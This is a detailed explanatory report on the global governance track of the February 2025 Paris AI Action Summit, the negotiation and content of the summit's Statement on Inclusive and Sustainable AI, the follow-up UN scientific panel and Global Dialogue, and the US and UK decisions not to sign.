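# The global governance track of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and the summit's declaration

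## Who led the global governance track and what it produced

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It brought together heads of state and government, company executives, researchers and civil society groups. One of its five preparatory tracks, the global governance track, dealt with how countries and institutions should coordinate their rules for AI. The track's working group met for seven months and surveyed the subjects and needs of AI governance. Its co-chairs, Henri Verdier of France and Abhishek Singh of India, then published a statement of the group's conclusions. That text is easy to confuse with the better-known Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which governments endorsed at the summit.

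### From AI safety to five themes

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The United Kingdom hosted the first, called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the new name reflected the biggest change, a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. A member of the summit's steering committee gave a similar account in *AI Action Summit*, a blog post from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society. The member wrote that the French government chose to leave the safety focus of the first two summits and promote open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion.

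Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, told a parliamentary committee five days before it opened that the French organisers had aimed to make the subject concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She also acknowledged the economic aim of putting France and Europe on the world map of AI. Her remarks are in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

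The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the official objectives as wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. The five tracks covered public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The trust track handled most of the work on the safety and security of AI models. The governance track addressed the broader question of which bodies should deal with which problems and who should have a seat in them.

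### The chain of responsibility

Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the leaders' meeting on 11 February, and Modi gave the opening address at Macron's invitation, according to *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (Embassy of India in Paris, 2025).

Bouverot ran the preparations under them. She spent twenty years at the telecommunications operator Orange and then became director general of GSMA, the association of the world's mobile operators, according to her biography at the Paris Peace Forum, *Anne Bouverot*. In 2017 she co-founded Fondation Abeona, which works on the effects of AI on society, and in 2024 she and the economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired the commission that advised the French government on AI. She also chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. She stayed on as special envoy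 for AI after the summit and still held the title in November 2025, according to IndBiz's *India-France hold third AI policy roundtable ahead of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025).

A steering committee supported her. It included about 40 countries and international institutions, according to the organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (about 30, according to the foreign ministry's page), along with representatives of universities, companies and civil society. The committee met five times and gave broad guidelines to five working groups, also known as contact groups, in which more than 700 people took part from the summer of 2024. A thematic envoy led each group: Verdier for global governance, Guillaume Poupard for trust in AI, Martin Tisné for public interest AI, Roxanne Varza for innovation and culture, and Sana de Courcelles for the future of work.

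India belonged to the steering committee and to all five groups, but the press kit lists it as co-chair of only one, the group on governance. An earlier plan had apparently included a third country. In a joint declaration with France on 26 September 2024, the Government of Canada (2024) announced that it had "accepted to co-chair" the same group, to continue work already under way in the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations. But only Singh and Verdier signed the group's final statement. It is unclear whether Canada stepped back or shared the chair for a time.

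### Verdier and Singh

Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs from November 2018 until 2025, was not a career diplomat. *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a study of the post by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, places him among the technical experts and entrepreneurs, while his predecessor had come up through the senior civil service. Verdier co-founded the data consultancy MFG Labs before taking over Etalab, the French administration's open data service, in 2013. Under him, Etalab launched the national data platform data.gouv.fr, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Henri Verdier*. He became the state's chief data officer in 2014 and later directed its interministerial digital department.

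The ambassador's office was small. Renaissance Numérique counted seven full-time posts in June 2025, and the office's remit ranged from cybersecurity and internet governance to the regulation of online platforms. Verdier now heads the foundation of Inria, France's national research institute for digital science. A decree of 10 December 2025 appointed Clara Chappaz, the minister responsible for AI at the time of the summit, to his old post, with AI added to the title, according to ActuIA's *Clara Chappaz*.

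Singh was an Additional Secretary, a senior civil service rank, at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. He also ran the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*. He had argued for international rules before, while head of the ministry's e-governance division. ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI* reports that he told a conference in Delhi that AI might remain confined to certain companies and countries without an agreed global framework. He has since left the ministry post, according to Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*.

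### What Verdier thought before the work began

In an interview on 14 May 2024, nine months before the summit, Verdier said that the greatest risk from AI was monopoly (*Are we moving towards global regulation of AI?*, 2024). He called this a question of democracy, because citizens lose control of something they ought to decide together if the economy, society and the media come to depend on a handful of companies that governments cannot regulate.

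His remedy was open source software and what he called the digital commons, shared resources that anyone may use and build on. He said that good open models already existed, but that it was still unclear whether governments would spend enough public money on training them for everyone's benefit.

Verdier gave much less weight to the idea that an autonomous AI might destroy humanity. He did not see it as a real possibility, "at least not with the models that are being developed right now", which limited his judgement to the systems of spring 2024 and left later ones open. He gave no argument for this view in the interview and moved on to dangers he thought more pressing, including deepfakes, attacks on computer systems, the manipulation of opinion, and human rights violations committed with tools that only powerful states once had. He also observed that international discussion was already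 turning from existential risk, the main subject at Bletchley Park, to matters like jobs and intellectual property.

He wanted countries to coordinate on regulating AI, but doubted that the rules themselves had to be new. Governments had tacitly agreed to leave social networks alone a decade earlier, and now faced trillion-dollar companies whose course was very hard to change. A country that restricts AI alone fears falling behind, so everyone would prefer to decide collectively. Yet he thought the EU's data protection regulation, the liability of media and publishers, and two or three other existing texts might be enough: "It's not a given that we need an entirely new framework." These views are compatible if what is missing is agreement between countries on principles. He proposed starting with that agreement and leaving treaties for later, and the working group went on to take the first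 step.

### The diagnosis

The track started from the claim that AI governance was fragmented and left most countries out. The AI Action Summit press kit calls the existing arrangements "piecemeal" and lists initiatives launched in parallel in very different formats: the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the Bletchley Park summit, and a February 2024 accord in Munich, signed only by companies, against deceptive AI in elections. Companies faced demanding commitments on paper, but no institution had the competence to check compliance. Rules that differed by region weighed most on small firms, which cannot afford to navigate several legal systems.

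According to the press kit, seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none.

These figures closely match those in the final report of the United Nations' expert body on AI, which found seven countries in every initiative and 118, not 119, in none. The press kit doesn't mention that the experts looked at a sample of seven prominent initiatives, all outside the United Nations. Their count therefore measures absence from groupings like the G7, and a government among the 118 could still take part in UN discussions on AI. The pattern is still stark, and the absent countries are mainly in the global South, according to the UN report. France is one of the seven countries in every initiative, which its foreign ministry presents as a diplomatic asset.

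The French organisers decided against a single global authority as the response to fragmentation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the founders of OpenAI have both suggested such a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. "One single governance initiative is not the answer", the summit's press kit states, and existing initiatives need coordination instead. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* quotes the same sentence from the summit's website and goes further, arguing that consolidation would be premature and that the present variety of efforts is a benefit. The organisers, by contrast, saw the variety as a problem to be managed, and promised to "clarify and design" a shared framework with all relevant actors. Bouverot likewise told the parliamentary committee that France wanted to clarify who leads on which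 aspects of AI.

### Seven months of meetings

The official texts give different numbers of participants in this work. The press kit lists 70 partners, including states, international organisations, businesses and civil society representatives. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, list 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, a total of 52. The larger number may include partners the organisers consulted outside the group, but neither text explains the difference.

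By the co-chairs' count, states held more than half of the places. The trust track included more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. The states' majority in the governance track is slightly at odds with the press kit, which calls inclusiveness "the watchword" of that track and insists on full participation by companies and civil society. A group on relations between international institutions will naturally attract governments, but ten organisations is a thin representation of civil society worldwide.

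The group's main task was to map AI governance, in what the co-chairs call a cartography. The map had to show the fields that governance should cover, the needs in each, and the gaps and overlaps between existing efforts. The members agreed at the outset that "governance" did not have to mean regulation and could also mean codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, shared good practice or open technical standards. This broad definition allowed governments with very different attitudes to regulation to work on the same map. It also meant that agreeing a field needed governance did not commit anyone to passing a law.

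### What the map contained

The co-chairs sort the results under four heads. The first consists of issues that established principles already address:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The list repeats the headings of the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, first adopted in 2019. On these topics, the group confirmed an existing consensus.

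The co-chairs then list newer issues that they think deserve attention, such as linguistic and cultural diversity, the structure of the AI market, and democratic access to the resources AI depends on. Verdier and Singh had both warned about AI in the hands of a few companies, so their earlier views plausibly influenced this list. But 29 governments took part, and nothing shows who proposed what.

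The most distinctive part of the map covers "enablers for progress", which the co-chairs sum up in the slogan "Code is law, infrastructure is politics". In this view, public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills matter as much to good governance as texts and commitments.

Verdier later illustrated the idea with India's digital payment system. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026) records his explanation, given under oath to a French committee of inquiry in March 2026. The Indian state requires every bank to implement a set of free programming interfaces, which more than six hundred private payment services use to compete with one another. Google has the largest share of the market, but it cannot shut out its rivals because it owns neither the data nor the infrastructure. The shared technical layer thus protects competition by design, where competition law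 would otherwise have to intervene after the fact. It is less clear whether the same approach would work for advanced AI models, which cost far more to build than a payment interface, and the co-chairs' statement does not address the question.

The last point is a call to anticipate the social consequences of AI, such as its effects on the future of work, as well as to follow the technology itself.

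### Where the group did not agree

The group agreed on what needs governing, but much less on how national systems should fit together. Singh and Verdier describe the exchanges on two subjects as "important" but "inconclusive". The first was interoperability, or how standards and public policies in different countries can work together. The second was how much international law should settle and how much should depend on the preferences of a nation or region.

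The co-chairs think the diversity of issues clearly calls for an overall governance system, but they add that the group had not properly debated the matter, so this is their own opinion and not a finding of the 52 participants. The press kit had promised to "clarify and design" a framework, and the group reached only a preliminary stage. Its co-chairs present this as a method that others should adopt, in which countries first build consensus on needs and only then design institutions. The method has some merit, because governments often find it easier to agree on a problem than on who should be in charge of it, but it also postpones the decisions that require governments to give something up.

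The group did begin the second stage. It compiled a review, titled AI Governance Framework, of governance initiatives by the main international organisations, regional bodies and multi-stakeholder groups. Each organisation supplied its own description. The rapporteurs concluded that they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these descriptions, and decided not to publish the review. They made it available to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the diplomats working on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

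Their caution is understandable, because an official French-Indian document that ranked or even described the work of other international bodies could have caused offence, especially if it contained errors. But this was the document closest to Bouverot's stated aim of clarifying who leads on what. The public received an account of the needs but could not compare it with the institutions supposed to meet them. A later memo from the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), lists a mapping of the themes, needs and actors of AI governance among the summit's results, although the co-chairs' published statement contains little about the actors.

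The Paris group's review was meant for use next by the United Nations, whose Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to give all 193 member states a seat alongside companies, civil society and researchers. Including every member state addresses the complaint about missing countries more directly than anything agreed in Paris. It is not known how far the diplomats in Geneva drew on the review.

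The co-chairs' text is also separate from the summit's Statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and other governments published. The Statement expresses the position of the countries that endorsed it, while the co-chairs' text is a report on a working group, signed by two officials.

### The GPAI meeting

The foreign ministry's memo lists one other result under governance, an informal ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). GPAI is an intergovernmental forum that grew out of the Canadian and French G7 presidencies of 2018 and 2019. It had 29 members in September 2024, when Canada and France were backing its merger with the OECD's AI work, and 44 by the time of the summit.

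The ministers met on 9 February 2025 at the French foreign ministry. France hosted the meeting jointly with Serbia and Slovakia, which shared the GPAI presidency, so it was not solely the work of Verdier's group. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that Macron, the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and the OECD's secretary-general Mathias Cormann presented the conclusions. The ministers also exchanged national news. For example, the Latvian Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development's *Minister Press Information* announced beforehand that Latvia's minister would explain her country's plans for a national AI centre.

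Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda declared an interest in joining GPAI, whose members had recently approved a procedure for applications. These were still only declarations of interest. The headline of The North Africa Post's *Morocco to join Global Partnership on AI* (2025) went further than the French press release in the article, which described an expression of interest. According to the press kit, the ministers would also agree on a new action plan for 2025. The ministry's memo of May 2025 reports progress in the talks on enlargement but does not mention a plan.

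The French organisers wanted to strengthen existing bodies such as GPAI, and new members from Africa and Asia would make GPAI more representative. But three of the seven candidates, Croatia, Malta and Romania, already had a voice in the European Union's AI rules as member states. Only four came from outside the EU, compared with the 118 countries that, according to the UN experts, took part in none of the initiatives they sampled.

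## How the Statement was negotiated and what it says

While Verdier and Singh's working group was surveying AI governance, governments were negotiating the Statement, the summit's political declaration. The most detailed public record of these talks comes from the European Union, because the European Commission needed the member states' agreement before endorsing the text on the Union's behalf.

### The negotiation as seen from Brussels

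On 19 November 2024, the European Commission told the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse any resulting statements. On 2 December, the Council authorised it to negotiate. The Commission then presented drafts to a Council working party on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, and national delegations could comment at the meetings or in writing. These dates come from the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to the member states' ambassadors. A register entry, the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists written comments from Austria dated 31 January, the day of the last meeting.

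The AI news site Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January from several sources and printed it in full in *Leaked*.

The Commission submitted the "final version" of the Statement to the Council on 4 February. The next day the Council opened a written procedure, in which governments vote by correspondence, and it extended the procedure twice. Voting closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Italy added a reservation that it would decide later whether to join one project in the text, a platform for public interest AI, because there were not yet enough details. The Élysée, the French president's office, issued the Statement on 11 February.

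This record shows only the EU's side of the negotiation. Accounts from other delegations are scarce and mostly concern the outcome. For example, the Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presents the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Reuters reported that a British spokesperson said discussions were still ongoing on 11 February, the day the Statement was published. It is unclear who wrote the first draft, or what countries such as China, Brazil and Canada asked for.

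### Three versions of the text

The leaked draft can be compared with two later versions of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The Council of the European Union (2025) circulated one on 7 February, and the other is the final text (AI Action Summit, 2025). They are almost identical, and the table lists the substantive differences.

| | Draft of 30 January | Council version of 7 February | Final text of 11 February |
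|---|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Limit to civil uses | No footnote | Footnote | Footnote |
| Founders of the public interest platform | Not named | Not named | Nine countries, in a footnote |
| Reference to the World Summit on the Information Society | None | None | Footnote |
| Existing work on AI governance | Takes note of discussions in other forums | "Worked towards a mapping" | Takes note of discussions in other forums |

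Transformer may have left out footnotes when it reproduced the draft, so the limit to civil uses may not be a late addition. The six priorities, the projects and the paragraph on safety have the same wording in all three versions. All three also misprint "through" as "though" where the signatories hope to improve their knowledge of the job market by creating a network of observatories.

The Council's note describes the version of 4 February as revised to reflect the delegations' feedback. Either most of that feedback was already in the draft of 30 January or it led to very few changes. The substantive bargaining probably took place earlier, over the drafts of 14 and 21 January and in talks outside the EU.

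In the body of the text, only the sentence about the working group's survey changed. In the Council version, the participants say they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the leaked draft and the final text, they only take note of "efforts and discussions related to international fora where AI governance is examined". The final Statement therefore does not mention the group's seven months of work.

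The Council's cover note to the 7 February version mentions only "a minor update in the title", which suggests that the text the member states had approved the evening before also contained the mapping sentence. If so, the Élysée published a different sentence from the one the EU had approved. These documents do not show who made the change, or whether anyone consulted the member states again. The change had no legal consequences, but it left the leaders' declaration with no acknowledgement of the governance track's main product.

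### What the signatories agreed

The Statement has six numbered paragraphs. A footnote to the title limits it to civil applications of AI, in line with the earlier summits, so military systems fall outside its scope. Yet paragraph 4 mentions humanitarian law, the branch of international law that governs armed conflict. The Statement does not explain how this reference fits with the footnote.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 place AI in the context of economic development. The signatories want to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacities. They favour open AI models that comply with each country's rules, and they present the summit's approach as open to governments, companies and civil society.

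Paragraph 3 acknowledges existing work by the UN, the African Union, the OECD, the G7 and others, and then sets six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses of AI that benefit workers and sustainable growth;
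- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

The English wording of the third priority is garbled. It ends with "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", which reads as if concentration were driving the recovery. The Élysée's French translation, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle, 2025), makes clear that innovation without concentration should support industrial recovery.

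The rest of paragraph 3 covers how to deliver these priorities, through initiatives that were at very different stages. The most advanced was the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support and connect public and private projects that serve the general interest. Its nine founders were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform became Current AI, a foundation in Paris with an initial investment of €400 million, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs. It funds projects in areas such as multilingual AI, protecting children, safety tools and controlled sharing of health and education data. By May 2025, ten governments had signed a charter in support.

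However, the words "have launched" are not evidence on their own that a project existed. The draft of 30 January already used the same past tense before the summit had begun, and Italy was still asking for details a week later.

The signatories welcome an observatory of AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that the observatory's creation became official at the summit. Nick Moës, who directs the think tank The Future Society, told Transformer that the observatory was an "important step forward" and matched recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit.

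France and two UN agencies also launched a separate coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which the Statement does not mention by name. The coalition began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Three months later, the foreign ministry counted almost 140 partners and 14 countries. These figures do not measure whether AI systems now use less energy.

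The commitment on work is weaker. The signatories recognise "the need" to learn more about AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories, which would help governments anticipate changes in workplaces and training. The network had not been launched at the time of the Statement, and the signatories do not name any founding members or say who would pay for it.

In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. A footnote links the call for inclusive dialogue to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that gave companies and civil society a recognised place in discussions of internet governance. At the end of the paragraph, the signatories support two UN projects, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance,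 and promise to align existing efforts and avoid duplication. That promise echoes the working group's diagnosis of fragmentation, but the signatories do not assign tasks to particular institutions.

Paragraph 5 covers trust and safety in three sentences. The signatories commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity, such as the spread of false content, and to continue work on transparency. They set no new commitments for developers of frontier AI, and this omission drew most of the criticism from safety campaigners.

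Paragraph 6 lists upcoming events for follow-up, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand. It does not mention the next summit in the series, which India was to host.

### What non-binding means

EU documents classify the Statement as a "non-binding instrument". A government that ignores it breaks no law, and no court or international body can enforce it. The text has no deadlines, spending obligations or reporting requirements, so it would be hard to show that a country had broken even a political commitment.

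Although the Statement has no legal force, the Commission needed the Council's approval to endorse it, because doing so would express a position of the whole Union. Governments also take such wording seriously because others can quote it in later negotiations. The lack of legal force applies only to the Statement itself. Current AI has its own charter and funding, which do not depend on whether any given signatory honours the rest of the text.

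### How many countries signed

Reports of the number of signatories range from 57 countries to about a hundred. Part of the confusion comes from the Élysée's first list, which numbers 58 countries but prints Estonia twice, so it contains only 57. It also includes 15 organisations. Seven are intergovernmental or regional bodies, including the UN, the OECD and GPAI. The others include the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

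The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French translation has the same 60 names. Both lists leave out the other organisations that endorsed the text, but they give the best available count of the countries.

Other totals are harder to reconcile:

- Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries, plus the two regional bodies.
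- Agence Europe attributes the joint call to "around a hundred countries", which looks like the number taking part in the summit.
- The French foreign ministry counted 64 countries and international organisations in May 2025. The first Élysée list yields exactly this total if one adds its 57 countries to the seven intergovernmental and regional bodies, but the ministry does not explain its figure.

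The 58 countries include all 27 EU member states, almost half of the total. Seven are African: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. China signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Statement had support on every inhabited continent, but many of the countries missing from earlier AI initiatives did not sign this one either.

### The UN scientific panel

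Five months before the summit, UN members had already committed in the Global Digital Compact to both of the UN projects in paragraph 4. The Statement's signatories "reaffirmed" that commitment without adding a date, a budget or a procedure. Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington traces the panel to a recommendation by the secretary-general's advisory body on AI, and the United Nations begins its history of the Dialogue with the Compact. Support from 58 countries, including China, may have helped keep the plans moving, but there is no evidence that the Paris text changed them.

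The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in the same resolution that established the Dialogue. Its 40 members come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations, and serve in a personal capacity. The panel's task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish a report each year, not to write rules.

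The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus but appointed the panel's members by vote. On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The members were appointed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine, which had signed the Paris Statement, supported the panel but objected to an expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's ties to Russian state institutions.

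The British representative did not oppose the appointments and urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that the list of members includes two nominations from the United States, despite Washington's objections. The members' terms run until February 2029.

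The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and governance. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act well but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the panel has begun to publish shorter thematic briefs.

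It is unclear how much weight governments will give this work. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies depend on a fragile balance. Their assessments must be politically relevant enough for governments to use, and their scientists free enough from political influence for the results to be credible.

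### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue held no full session in 2025. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, held an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva on 10 July, which Bouverot co-chaired (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). But that event was part of ITU's annual AI for Good summit and took place before the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue.

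The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Their summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, gives attendance as more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. By either count, far more countries took part than had signed in Paris.

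The panel presented its findings, and participants discussed them under four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. On the second theme, ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, said many countries lack the capacity to oversee AI. This problem receives less attention than computing power or internet access. Speakers also discussed developing countries' need for help with testing systems, setting standards for public purchases and reporting incidents.

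Agreement was limited. The EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars compared the statements that delegations had submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The article found that the prospects for concrete commitments were best on universal access to AI and the capacity to govern it. Access was also the first priority in the Paris Statement, where signatories could endorse both access and human rights.

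The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Its task is harder than the first session's, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance, in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first session's co-chairs reported that countries still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, and the Paris working group had left much the same questions open.

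## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed declarations at earlier AI summits, but neither endorsed the Paris Statement. The British government gave two reasons on the day and repeated them for months. The American government appears never to have publicly explained its objections to the text. The evidence for its motives comes from a speech, unnamed officials and the declaration it endorsed a year later.

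### Expectations before the summit

Transformer published the leaked draft in the week before the summit and doubted that the new Trump administration would sign a text about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told the site that if the final version was similar, signing would not be in the administration's interests and "the UK should strongly consider also declining to sign". He also objected that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical AI research or on government testing of AI systems.

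The final version was almost identical, and both governments did what Bradley had suggested. The organisers may also have expected the American refusal. PYMNTS cited a source close to them who said it was expected because the United States resists strict regulation.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke at the summit on 11 February, shortly after Modi. It was his first foreign address in office and lasted about fifteen minutes, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *Read* placed above its transcript.

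Vance mainly argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers online privacy, loaded smaller firms with compliance costs, and he accused the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, of pushing American companies towards censorship. He accepted that governments should stop predators from reaching children online. But he thought it "something quite different" to keep adults from an opinion that officials consider misinformation, as the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports.

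Vance also promised that the United States would build the most powerful AI systems at home, with chips designed and made in America. DGA Group, an advisory firm, points out in *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that Taiwan makes the vast majority of AI chips. Vance welcomed other countries as partners, but he was troubled by reports that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. "America cannot and will not accept that", he said, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*.

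In the last part of his argument, Vance warned that working with authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He spoke of cheap CCTV and 5G equipment that such governments subsidise and export. He did not name China, whose vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away. Vance left before Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

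Journalists, including Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, used Vance's speech to explain why the United States declined to sign. However, none of the extracts Hallam quotes mentions the Statement, and Vance's complaint about regulation does not apply well to a non-binding text.

The speech and the Statement shared some aims. In *The Paris AI Summit*, a post on an Oxford blog about AI ethics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green note that Vance wanted AI to raise workers' wages and objected to rules that protect large companies from new competitors. Jobs and market concentration are also among the Statement's priorities. They see more conflict over free speech, because some people may read the call for "inclusive" AI as ideological bias. They also see a possible conflict over energy, because Vance wanted the United States to produce much more of it for AI.

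### What unnamed sources said about the American objections

The reports about the text itself all rely on people who did not give their names:

- The headline words "inclusive and sustainable" put the Americans off, according to reports that DGA Group summarises.
- The Times reported that the United States did not want the Statement to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, relays this account.
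- An official from a signatory country, who was present for the talks, told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism was the problem. The article is reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.
- The American delegation asked for language critical of China and did not get it, according to DGA Group, which does not give a source.

These accounts are compatible, and most of the wording they mention is in the Statement. The exception is existential risk, which appears in neither the final text nor the draft of 30 January. If the Times was right, the drafters had either left it out from the start or removed it early. The French organisers apparently chose to keep the references to the environment and the UN, even at the risk of losing the American signature.

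Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* states that the United States did not immediately explain its decision. Later remarks by Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, are the closest to an official explanation. In a speech at the UN Security Council, he called existential risk an "ideological fixation," along with social equity and climate "catastrophism," according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. These are nearly the same subjects the unnamed sources listed in Paris. His remarks make the earlier reports more believable but do not confirm them, because he was describing American policy in general.

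### Britain's two reasons

The British government said little for most of 11 February. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that it would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". Later that day, the government said that it agreed with much of the declaration but had two objections, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. It said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

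The UK did join other initiatives at the summit, signing up to the Coalition for Sustainable AI and backing a statement on cybersecurity. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, later added an agreement on AI's impact on the workforce.

Both objections have some basis in the text. The signatories don't specify which institution should do what, or discuss how AI could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Still, governments often sign vague declarations, and these gaps don't obviously justify refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with".

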